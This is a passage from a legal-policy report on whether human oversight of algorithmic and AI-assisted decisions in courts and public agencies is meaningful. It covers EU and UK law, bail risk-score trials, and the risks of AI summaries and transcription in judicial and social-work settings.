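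| Understanding | Enables overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Uses the system according to the supplier's instructions |
| A doubtful output | Makes it possible to disregard, override or reverse the output | Gives the overseer authority to do so |
| A dangerous fault | Provides a way to stop the system safely | Monitors the system, suspends it if it presents a risk and informs the supplier |
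| The affected person | | Tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them |

The statute therefore explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when other evidence supports a different conclusion. But Article 14 requires the supplier only to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, which is far easier than enabling them to resist it. Neither article mentions how much time an overseer needs, although a court could perhaps treat time as part of the "necessary support" that the public body must provide.

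These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Council adopted it on June 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Under the timetable in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the duties begin on December 2, 2027 for benefits and court systems, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already used into compliance. For now, Europeans who want a human involved in decisions about them must rely mainly on Article 22.

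### When the design makes oversight hard

If a supplier delivers a benefits tool that shows officials only a red "high risk" label, they cannot tell a good label from a bad one, even if the agency has trained them thoroughly and given them full authority to override the tool. Under the Act, the supplier is at fault, and a regulator can fine it or order it to correct the tool. The agency does not have to redesign the screen, and usually could not. But it must suspend the tool if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

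The supplier can pass some of this burden back to the agency, because Article 14 lets it meet the requirement partly through measures that it identifies for the agency to carry out. Its instructions could say that a trained official must check every label against the file, and it could then treat the agency as responsible for whatever the official misses. A regulator might not accept this if the supplier could easily have shown the reasons for each label, because the Act expects suppliers to build in measures where that is technically feasible. But it will often be unclear whether an error is due to the system's design or the agency's staffing.

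Poland's employment service had problems with both the design of its system and the way it was used. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined their support, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Advisers could override the algorithm, but the way the results were displayed made it hard to judge whether they suited the person. Advisers also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under the AI Act, the supplier would be responsible for the display and the employment service for nearly everything else, and advisers would have needed both to fix their share of the problems before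 they could do their job.

A court that adopts a general-purpose chatbot to help apply the law to cases might become responsible for designing the oversight of a model it cannot alter. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier normally has to help with documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Terms that warn against using a product where legal rights are at stake, as Microsoft's do for Copilot, might be enough to release the supplier from that duty. It is unclear whether one judge's regular use of a chatbot would count as changing its purpose, or whether only a decision by the court as a whole would.

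### What the European Data Protection Supervisor adds

The Supervisor's paper sets a higher standard than any of these laws, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation, so nobody can sue on it. It defines oversight as meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, which a legal test may fail to check. The guidelines on Article 22 concern the reviewer's position and what she considers. An official with full authority who reads every file would therefore satisfy the guidelines, but she would not meet the Supervisor's definition if her changes made the decisions no better. Lawyers need evidence to establish whether officials improve decisions, because job descriptions don't show it.

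The paper adopts a slightly reworded version of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, then describes what an employer must provide before anyone can meet them. Reviewers need enough time, which varies with the task, since checking that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver broke the law. They also need training that includes examples of the system's failures, and they must be able to override the system without fear of consequences at work.

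Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why a legal test of human oversight should consider reviewers' intentions as well as their authority and competence. Between 2016 and 2019, the government compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and, according to the EDPS, had the theoretical power and understanding to override them. Many processed the notices without proper review because managers had set volume targets.

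The Supervisor also warns against using a reviewer to excuse a poor system. The suppliers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a tool that recommended cancer treatments, assumed that doctors would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the paper proposes that the organisation presume the decision is automated. This resembles the SCHUFA test, but it puts the burden on the organisation before an applicant has gone to court.

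### Rules written for judges

Long-standing principles already require judges to decide cases themselves, and the recent rules mostly apply those principles to AI. In the speech *AI in Arbitration* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, suggests that parties in court "might justly claim a constitutional right" to a human judge. He distinguishes people who agree to arbitration, because they choose the process that will bind them.

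In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated October 9, 2026, guides the senior judges and officials who decide which tools the courts adopt. It promises strict safeguards and "robust testing", and limits AI to supporting judicial decisions. The statement complements the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers individual judges and their clerks, legal advisers and support staff. The guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts and for administrative work but warns against it for legal research or analysis, as the law firm Wiggin explains in *AI and the Judiciary*.

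Its main safeguard is judges' "personal responsibility" for all material produced in their name. Sir Colin Birss, the judge who leads on AI, used that phrase in a statement reproduced by the UK Human Rights Blog (2025). This makes judges answerable for errors but doesn't establish how much checking is enough. A judge who signs an AI summary unread is as responsible for it as one who compared it with every statement. The warnings that Wisconsin's highest court ordered in *State v. Loomis* have a similar limit, since they inform the judge but provide no check on what she then does.

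Colombia's Constitutional Court applied such principles to a judge's use of ChatGPT in ruling T-323 of 2024. In January 2023, the judge, in Cartagena, was deciding whether a health insurer had to waive fees for an autistic child's treatment. He put several legal questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found that he had not handed the decision over to ChatGPT, because he had reached and justified it before asking. It also said that judges must be open about using AI, verify what it produces, and never let it replace human reasoning. The court told the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council adopted in December 2024.

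The Colombian test depends heavily on whether the judge reached a view before reading the AI's answer. A judge who reads the answer first may never form an independent view to compare it with. An outsider can seldom check which came first, because a judge may write her reasons in a different order from the one in which she thought of them.

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, an April 2026 case in which Quebec's Superior Court set aside a sole arbitrator's award after an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it. The court held that arbitrators may use AI to assist them, but that AI must not drive the decision. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports the court's reasoning that the arbitrator had in effect delegated his authority, because the fictitious sources were central to his reasoning and he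 had not verified the outcome. The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The Canadian Judicial Council similarly prohibits judges from delegating decisions to any third party, including AI.

This was an easy case because anyone could look up the citations and find that they were invented. An arbitrator who delegated just as completely to a tool that cited real cases would leave much less evidence. The ruling therefore gives parties a useful remedy against careless delegation, but the remedy is weak when the tool's work looks competent.

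### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four situations. It treats the AI Act's high-risk duties as if they were already in force and assumes that they apply to the system.

| | Article 22 and SCHUFA | UK Act of 2025 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | European Data Protection Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official approves 200 outputs a day | Passes only if she can consider the relevant data in the time | Same test, but a failure may still be lawful | Could pass, since neither article mentions time | Fails unless each check is very quick |
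| An official may override but must justify it to a manager | Passes if he can really change the outcome | Same | Passes if he has real authority | Fails if he fears the consequences |
| Another body treats a score as final | Fails, because the score is itself the decision | Fails, because nobody is meaningfully involved | The public body fails, having left nobody to oversee the score | Fails |
| A judge edits an AI draft | Passes if she considers the evidence herself | Same | Depends on the design and on her training and support | Depends on whether she had the time and information to disagree |

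#### The official with 200 outputs a day

An official who works seven and a half hours without a break has two minutes and 15 seconds for each output. That may be ample time to confirm that a claimant lives in the right town. But if the file takes ten minutes to read, she can't have considered all the relevant data, and under Article 22 her approvals are probably automated decisions. They would then be unlawful unless legislation authorised full automation with safeguards. In Britain the agency could continue if it informed claimants, offered them a proper human review and used no sensitive data. The AI Act offers the weakest protection here, because a trained official with authority to override outputs satisfies most of Article 26 however fast she has to work. Claimants would have to argue that the agency had denied her the necessary support.

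#### The official who must justify an override

Oversight can still be meaningful when officials must explain an override. Judges routinely explain their decisions, and written reasons may reveal a fault that the supplier ought to correct. But accepting the output needs no explanation, which makes it the easier choice, as Sterz and colleagues warned. An employer could remove this imbalance by requiring short reasons for both acceptances and overrides, or by having the manager also review a sample of acceptances. The arrangement would probably satisfy all three laws on paper. To show that the official's authority was not real, a claimant would need evidence of what happened to people who used it, such as the Polish managers' instructions not to override.

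#### The score that another body treats as final

BOSCO comes close to making a fully automated decision, because the electricity company has to follow its result. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the program's output is the decision, and the company's refusal letter adds no human judgement. The Spanish state would then need legislation that authorises the automated decision and protects the applicant.

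When an agency buys a score from a company, the decision may count as automated under both EU and British law, but the duties may fall on different parties. After SCHUFA, the company that calculates the score can be the decision-maker, so the applicant can demand an explanation from the party that knows the method. The British Act concerns involvement "in the taking of the decision", which suggests that the agency is the decision-maker. The SCHUFA ruling came after Britain had left the EU, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it. A British claimant may therefore have a clear right to an explanation from an agency that cannot give one, unless the agency's contract requires the supplier to help.

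#### The judge who edits an AI draft

Whether the judge's oversight is meaningful depends largely on what she did before she received the draft. If she had read the evidence, decided the case and asked the model only to set out her reasons, the Colombian court would probably accept the ruling, as would the Quebec court if she had checked the citations. If she received the draft first, corrected the grammar and softened two paragraphs, she may have edited the ruling without deciding the case. Article 22 might then treat the ruling as automated, even though she signed it. In either case, the English guidance would count against her to the extent that the draft contained the model's own legal analysis, though breaching guidance does not by itself make a judgment invalid.

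The losing party usually can't tell whether the judge or the AI made the decision. In Colombia, judges must disclose that they used AI, so the losing party at least knows to ask. The English guidance does not generally require judges to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so an English litigant may have a right to a human decision but no way to find out whether he received one.

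## Whether judges and officials correct risk scores

A law that requires a person in the decision assumes that this person will catch the software's errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly fail to do so. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments rely on people to catch the errors of the algorithms they use.
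2. People cannot do this reliably.
3. Rules that require human oversight therefore give a false sense of security, and they shift the blame for bad outcomes onto front-line staff.

For the first premise, Green collected 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers on controversial American risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen, including all ten papers on risk tools, stress that a person keeps discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, though none defines it precisely. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and those who cited research usually did so to express reservations.

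The second premise rests partly on decades of research into automation bias, the tendency to follow software's bad advice or fail to act because it raised no alert. Training reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also points out that an agency often buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong.

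Much of this research tested laypeople or workers in other fields, not judges. Green also accepts that better design might help, such as having people record a provisional decision before they see the score. His second premise is therefore a testable claim about how people perform under present arrangements.

His conclusion about blame draws on cases such as a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police had relied on a false match from face-recognition software. The police chief and representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

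### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose that software makes yes-or-no recommendations and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *p* of the wrong recommendations, but she also overrides a share *q* of the correct ones. The final error rate consists of the errors she missed plus the errors she introduced:

*e*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *e*)*q*

This is lower than the software's own error rate only if

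*ep* > (1 − *e*)*q*

If the software is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, it makes 100 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 50. If she also overrides 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, she adds 45 errors, for a total of 95. If she overrides 6% of them, she adds 54, for a total of 104, which is more than the software would make without her. Her review reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are right.

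The condition becomes stricter as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to spoil.

| Software's error rate | Share of correct recommendations that a reviewer who catches half the errors can override before she makes things worse |
|---|---|
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

The table assumes that the reviewer still catches half the errors when they become rare, which is probably generous. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with low-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. He concluded that people and AI together may sometimes get the best results with a worse AI, depending on the people and how much effort they make.

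Risk scores are hard to correct partly because nobody could have foreseen many of their errors. A defendant with a 30% chance of missing court may turn up or not, and the file may contain nothing that would tell a judge which. If a tool's recommendations are wrong 30% of the time and the judge can catch only a tenth of the errors, she adds more errors than she removes once she overrides more than 4.3% of the correct recommendations. This calculation counts a needless detention and a missed hearing as equally bad.

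The formula compares reviewed software with the same software working alone. A court deciding whether to adopt a score needs to compare judges who see the score with judges who don't. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, the two comparisons gave different results. Participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than participants who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm did alone. The recommendation also reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but among defendants at high risk its effect differed between the two groups.

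### Two trials with real judges

The best evidence comparing judges' decisions with and without a risk score comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how court employees numbered cases in order of arrival and, only for even-numbered cases, gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the criminal history used to produce them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence sometimes described the defendant's job, family and years in the area.

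The judge then either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature, without a deposit. A researcher can see whether people released on a signature came back to court, but not whether people given cash bail would have come back without it. Because the cases were randomised, the groups with and without the score should contain the same share of people who would come back if released on a signature. So if judges with the score release more of these people, they must be setting needless bail for correspondingly fewer.

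In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They found no significant change in judges' errors when judges saw the score. This held for both kinds of error, needless bail and mistaken release, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in this trial followed the recommendation 70% of the time. In the trial's own figures, judges who saw the recommendation made the same decision in 75.5% of cases, and judges who never saw it agreed with it in 69.9%. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and the score increased it by only about six percentage points. A court can learn little about a tool's influence from how often judges follow it unless the court also knows how often they would have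 made the same decision without it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger trial in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision on paper, without a hearing, and again received the PSA in a random half of cases.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| First arrests studied | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Decision matched the recommendation, judge had not seen it | 69.9% | 42.3% |
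| Decision matched the recommendation, judge had seen it | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation she had seen | 7.4% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation she had seen | 17.1% | 5.6% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. When judges disagreed with the tool, those in Dane County were usually more lenient than it recommended, while those in Utah were far harsher. When the PSA recommended release, Utah judges who had seen the recommendation still required cash bail about 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who had not.

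Whether the risk score improved judges' decisions in Utah depends on how one weighs the harms. The score made judges less likely to require cash bail, so it looks better the more harmful one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of weights, and for some they could not tell from the data whether judges decided better with or without the score.

They also point out that the PSA estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether cash bail would change that, which a judge also needs to know. Some high-risk defendants would offend with or without cash bail, and bail may make some people more likely to offend. If a judge releases a high-risk defendant without bail because she thinks it would do no good, she overrides the recommendation, but the score may still be accurate.

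Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the Dane County judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations alone. Following every recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail. For missed court dates, the judges did better than the tool if needless bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it was also harsher than the judges. Newer models might do better, but the test is a reason not to assume that judges are wrong to be cautious about a tool.

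Both trials involved particular judges in particular places. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond differently to recommendations, and found that these differences can change the measured effect of a score. A county whose judges trust software more than Dane County's do might therefore get a different result.

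### Which judges override well

An average can hide good overrides that cancel out bad ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates the two, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received risk scores and a recommendation, along with facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and a pretrial officer's concerns. They overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

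A judge may override the algorithm because she predicts differently or because she is more willing to take a risk. To compare only their predictions, Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the researchers used those judges' results to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

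On average, the judges did worse than the algorithm. The share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance when they overrode it. But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, which means they had useful information that it lacked.

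The better and weaker judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often. They differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor, and too little to aggravating factors, which are much stronger predictors. They also relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling. In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay.

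The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) found that their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points in the work periods after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases.

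An earlier study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, suggests why overrides go wrong. Judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and to jail low-risk people facing a serious one.

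In the researchers' simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant missing court. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it applied their usual standards without their day-to-day variation.

These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judges did better than the tool. Part of the reason may be that the studies measured performance differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including the local rules that turned scores into advice to set cash bail. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed the effect of the cut-off. A tool can rank defendants quite well and still come with a cut-off that is too harsh. A lenient judge who overrides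 it is then correcting the county's choice of cut-off, and may be right to do so even if she ranks defendants no better than the tool does. The tools, judges and defendants also differed, so findings about one score can't establish how judges would do with another.

### Overrides that are not mistakes

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But in the final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the score had not detectably improved public safety or reduced imprisonment, because judges also systematically departed from the recommendations.

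According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, a defendant's age, marital status and job helped predict when a judge would be more lenient than the tool advised. Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. In a tentative simulation where judges always followed the tool's recommendations, sentences were shorter and imprisonment fell, but reoffending rose slightly.

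Not all these departures are failed corrections. In the city Angelova studied, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so accuracy was a fair test of their overrides. A sentencing judge must also consider blame and punishment, and may reasonably think that a 19-year-old man deserves a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old who committed the same offence, even if the younger man is more likely to reoffend. No such reason justifies the longer sentences for black defendants. Reoffending figures don't show which kind of departure a judge has made, so a court evaluating overrides at sentencing also has to look at the judges' reasons.

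### Officials outside the courts

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. Green himself cites the study as evidence that staff could override many algorithmic errors.

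The staff probably succeeded because they had other information about the family, which a badly wrong score would often contradict. They would have as much trouble as a bail judge in noticing a badly chosen weight.

Green cites a study of London police who relied too heavily on live face recognition, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. By contrast, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) studied inspectors who trusted two algorithms too little. Both algorithms predicted substantially better than the inspectors, but the inspectors overrode them, and the overrides did not serve the department's other goals either. It is hard to write one instruction for both groups, because advice to be more sceptical would help the police but make the inspectors' decisions worse.

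Officials may also follow an algorithm's advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave no evidence of automation bias, in the sense of participants following an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not replicate this result. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert.

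If people mainly check advice that surprises them, staff who share an algorithm's bias are the least likely to correct it. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports this concern, although it tested private-sector work. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Each professional saw only a few candidates, and discrimination is hard to recognise in single cases. An agency can compare thousands of decisions and find patterns that its individual reviewers could not see.

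### Too much trust or too little

The evidence makes it unlikely that most judges simply follow risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research on judges does not suggest over-reliance. Judges often override the recommendations, and in Virginia the recommendations' influence shrank over time. A meta-analysis of 22 studies also found only small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after risk tools were introduced, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

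Yet recommendations can influence judges considerably in close cases. In the city Angelova studied, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a mistake harms judges less when they have followed a recommendation, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, judges may follow the advice without believing it is accurate, and training them about automation bias would do little to change that.

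Green writes that American judges regularly depart from risk scores, usually to detain people whom the tool would release, and often more harshly for black defendants. His argument is about whether these overrides are any good, so evidence that they are frequent does not contradict it. Angelova's results strongly support him on that question. A regulator who checks only how often staff disagree with the software would mistake a judge who overrides 18% of recommendations at random for a careful overseer.

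Green's second premise still needs qualifying. The best tenth of judges in Angelova's study and the screeners in Allegheny County did correct algorithms, and Dane County's judges set less needless bail than the PSA advised. People can oversee a risk score when they have relevant information that the score lacks and use that information consistently. Most of the judges in Angelova's study had such information but used it badly. Green's conclusion about false security is convincing where a legislature or court treats the power to override as a safeguard in itself, as the Wisconsin court largely did in *Loomis*. It is weaker where an agency has measured the effects of its reviewers' overrides, as Green roughly wants agencies to do before they adopt a system.

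It is difficult, however, to measure how well an individual judge overrides risk scores. The judges in Angelova's study averaged about 600 cases each, but the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to be reliable. The better judges were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A chief judge who wanted to let only the better judges override the score could not reliably identify them.

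## Whether judges can check text written by AI

A bail judge who overrides a risk score knows what the software recommended, and researchers can find out later whether the defendant came to court. A language model's summary of the evidence gives the judge no recommendation to accept or reject. If the summary leaves out something important, the case may end without anyone noticing.

### Omission, emphasis and framing

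Suppose a model summarizes 200 pages of witness statements in 40 sentences. The judge can check each sentence against the passage it came from, which takes two hours at three minutes a sentence. She will find false statements this way, but not an alibi that the summary omits, because she looks up only the passages behind the 40 sentences. To rule out omissions, she has to read all 200 pages. If she reads 20 of them at random, and only one page in the file mentions the alibi, her chance of finding it is one in ten.

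Emphasis is harder to check because there may be no error to find. A summary could have three sentences on a defendant's temper and half a sentence on the witness who saw him elsewhere, and still be accurate. Even a judge who had read the whole file might only feel that the summary was slanted, and a colleague might disagree.

When a model drafts a ruling, it also settles which issue comes first and which facts belong to it. The judge who edits the draft may improve every sentence without asking whether the ruling should have started with a different issue. In *Invisible Judgments*, US magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) calls such choices "micro-judgments". Current tools make dozens of them in seconds and present only a polished answer, which Dominguez Braswell thinks is far more dangerous than invented citations. The essay is one judge's opinion and doesn't test any tool, but it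 cites an experiment with 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced their decisions.

Judges have long relied on memos from law clerks, who also choose what to include and how to frame it. But a judge can ask a clerk why a memo leaves out an alibi, and expect an answer from someone who has read the file. In a contested case, each side's lawyers have a strong reason to point out what an AI summary omits, so they may be the best check available, provided they can see it. English judges generally don't have to disclose that they used an AI summary. According to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a tax tribunal judge did disclose using Microsoft Copilot to summarise the parties' documents, in September 2025.

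### One neighbour's words, from interview to judgment

Changes in meaning become harder to notice as a text passes from one tool to the next. For example, a social worker might record an interview with a neighbour about two parents whose children the council may take into care, and a passing lorry might drown out part of the recording.

| Stage | What the words have become | Who could notice the change |
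|---|---|---|
| Interview | "I heard shouting most nights. It could have been their television." | |
| Transcript | "I heard shouting most nights." | The social worker, if she reads it while she still remembers the interview; the neighbour, if she asks him to check it; anyone who knows what he said and still has the audio |
| Summary | A neighbour reports nightly shouting. | A judge or lawyer who compares it with the transcript could correct "nightly" but would find no mention of a television |
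| Draft judgment | The neighbour's evidence confirms that the parents argued every night. | The judge, if she asks what the neighbour actually heard; the parents' lawyer, if he questions the neighbour at the hearing |

A judge could check the summary perfectly against the transcript and still miss the error involving the television, because the transcript already contains it. The social worker and the neighbour have the best chance of catching it, within days of the interview. After that, the parents depend on someone questioning the neighbour again.

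Transcription tools can make such gaps harder to notice. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports the legal charity JUSTICE's findings on tools that British social workers use. Some of these tools include a language model that infers words when the audio is poor or contains long silences. Ellen Lefley, the charity's deputy legal director, says suppliers have accepted the resulting risk of fabrication "as a design choice" in return for more plausible text. Ordinary mishearings are often easy to spot. Sargeant describes speech recognition software that turned "my lady" into "melody" when transcribing recordings of the UK Supreme Court. But when a language model fills a gap, the text reads naturally, so a reviewer has no reason to question it.

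Some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default, but care proceedings usually last much longer. If a parent later says "I never said that", the court has no recording to check and has to weigh the parent's memory against the social worker's. Lefley points out that a parent could also falsely deny an accurate note, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 people who worked with or oversaw AI transcription tools in 17 local authorities and found examples of such errors. One AI summary stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts when they had not. Interviewees also reported misheard accents and irrelevant material in children's files. The interviews don't measure how often these errors happen, but they did reveal a gap in oversight, because staff had widely differing views on who was responsible for it (Eichler, 2026,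 *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*).

JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and families to agree standards for family cases, including rules on keeping audio. Police and prosecutors already stress the importance of keeping audio in criminal cases. Family Law's *AI court transcription pilot aims to cut costs and improve victims’ access* (2026) reports that the government is studying AI transcripts of court hearings. According to New Law Journal, the Law Society has asked for safeguards that include keeping the recordings. Lefley thinks it unrealistic to expect suppliers to change their tools unprompted. A council could require longer storage when it buys a tool, but it would then have to protect a large collection of very private conversations.

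The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that summarises asylum interviews. According to Sargeant, technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. With the remaining summaries, caseworkers reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and a sample of their decisions passed quality checks about as often as their colleagues' did. Because the specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, the trial didn't show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults themselves.

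### Rulings and reports that nobody had checked

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

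The judges explained what happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both courts published drafts that had not gone through the usual review.

These explanations suggest the ordinary checks might have worked if someone had done them. The lawyers found the errors easily because a quotation is either in the cited case or not. They would have had much more trouble proving that a draft gave too little weight to their best witness.

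The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes *Cornwall County Council v M*, in which an English family court found equally plain signs that text had not been reviewed. An independent social worker had written expert assessments for a case about the care of three children. When asked about an earlier report, she had said that she used Copilot only in a limited way, reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. Later reports contained remarks apparently left over from Copilot's drafting advice, including that a version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge saw no significant issue with using Copilot for transcription, spelling and grammar. The problem was that the social worker seemed not to have read the result. Without these remarks, the court would have had only her assurance that she had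 reviewed the reports, and the guidance for English judges relies on much the same kind of assurance.

### The trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges and a language model took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT. They randomly divided 1,559 volunteer judges from 118 courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, into three groups.

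| | JudgeGPT and training in its use | JudgeGPT and a general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Average logins, compared with judges who had no access | 56 more | 10 more | |
| Average prompts, compared with judges who had no access | 212 more | 25 more | |

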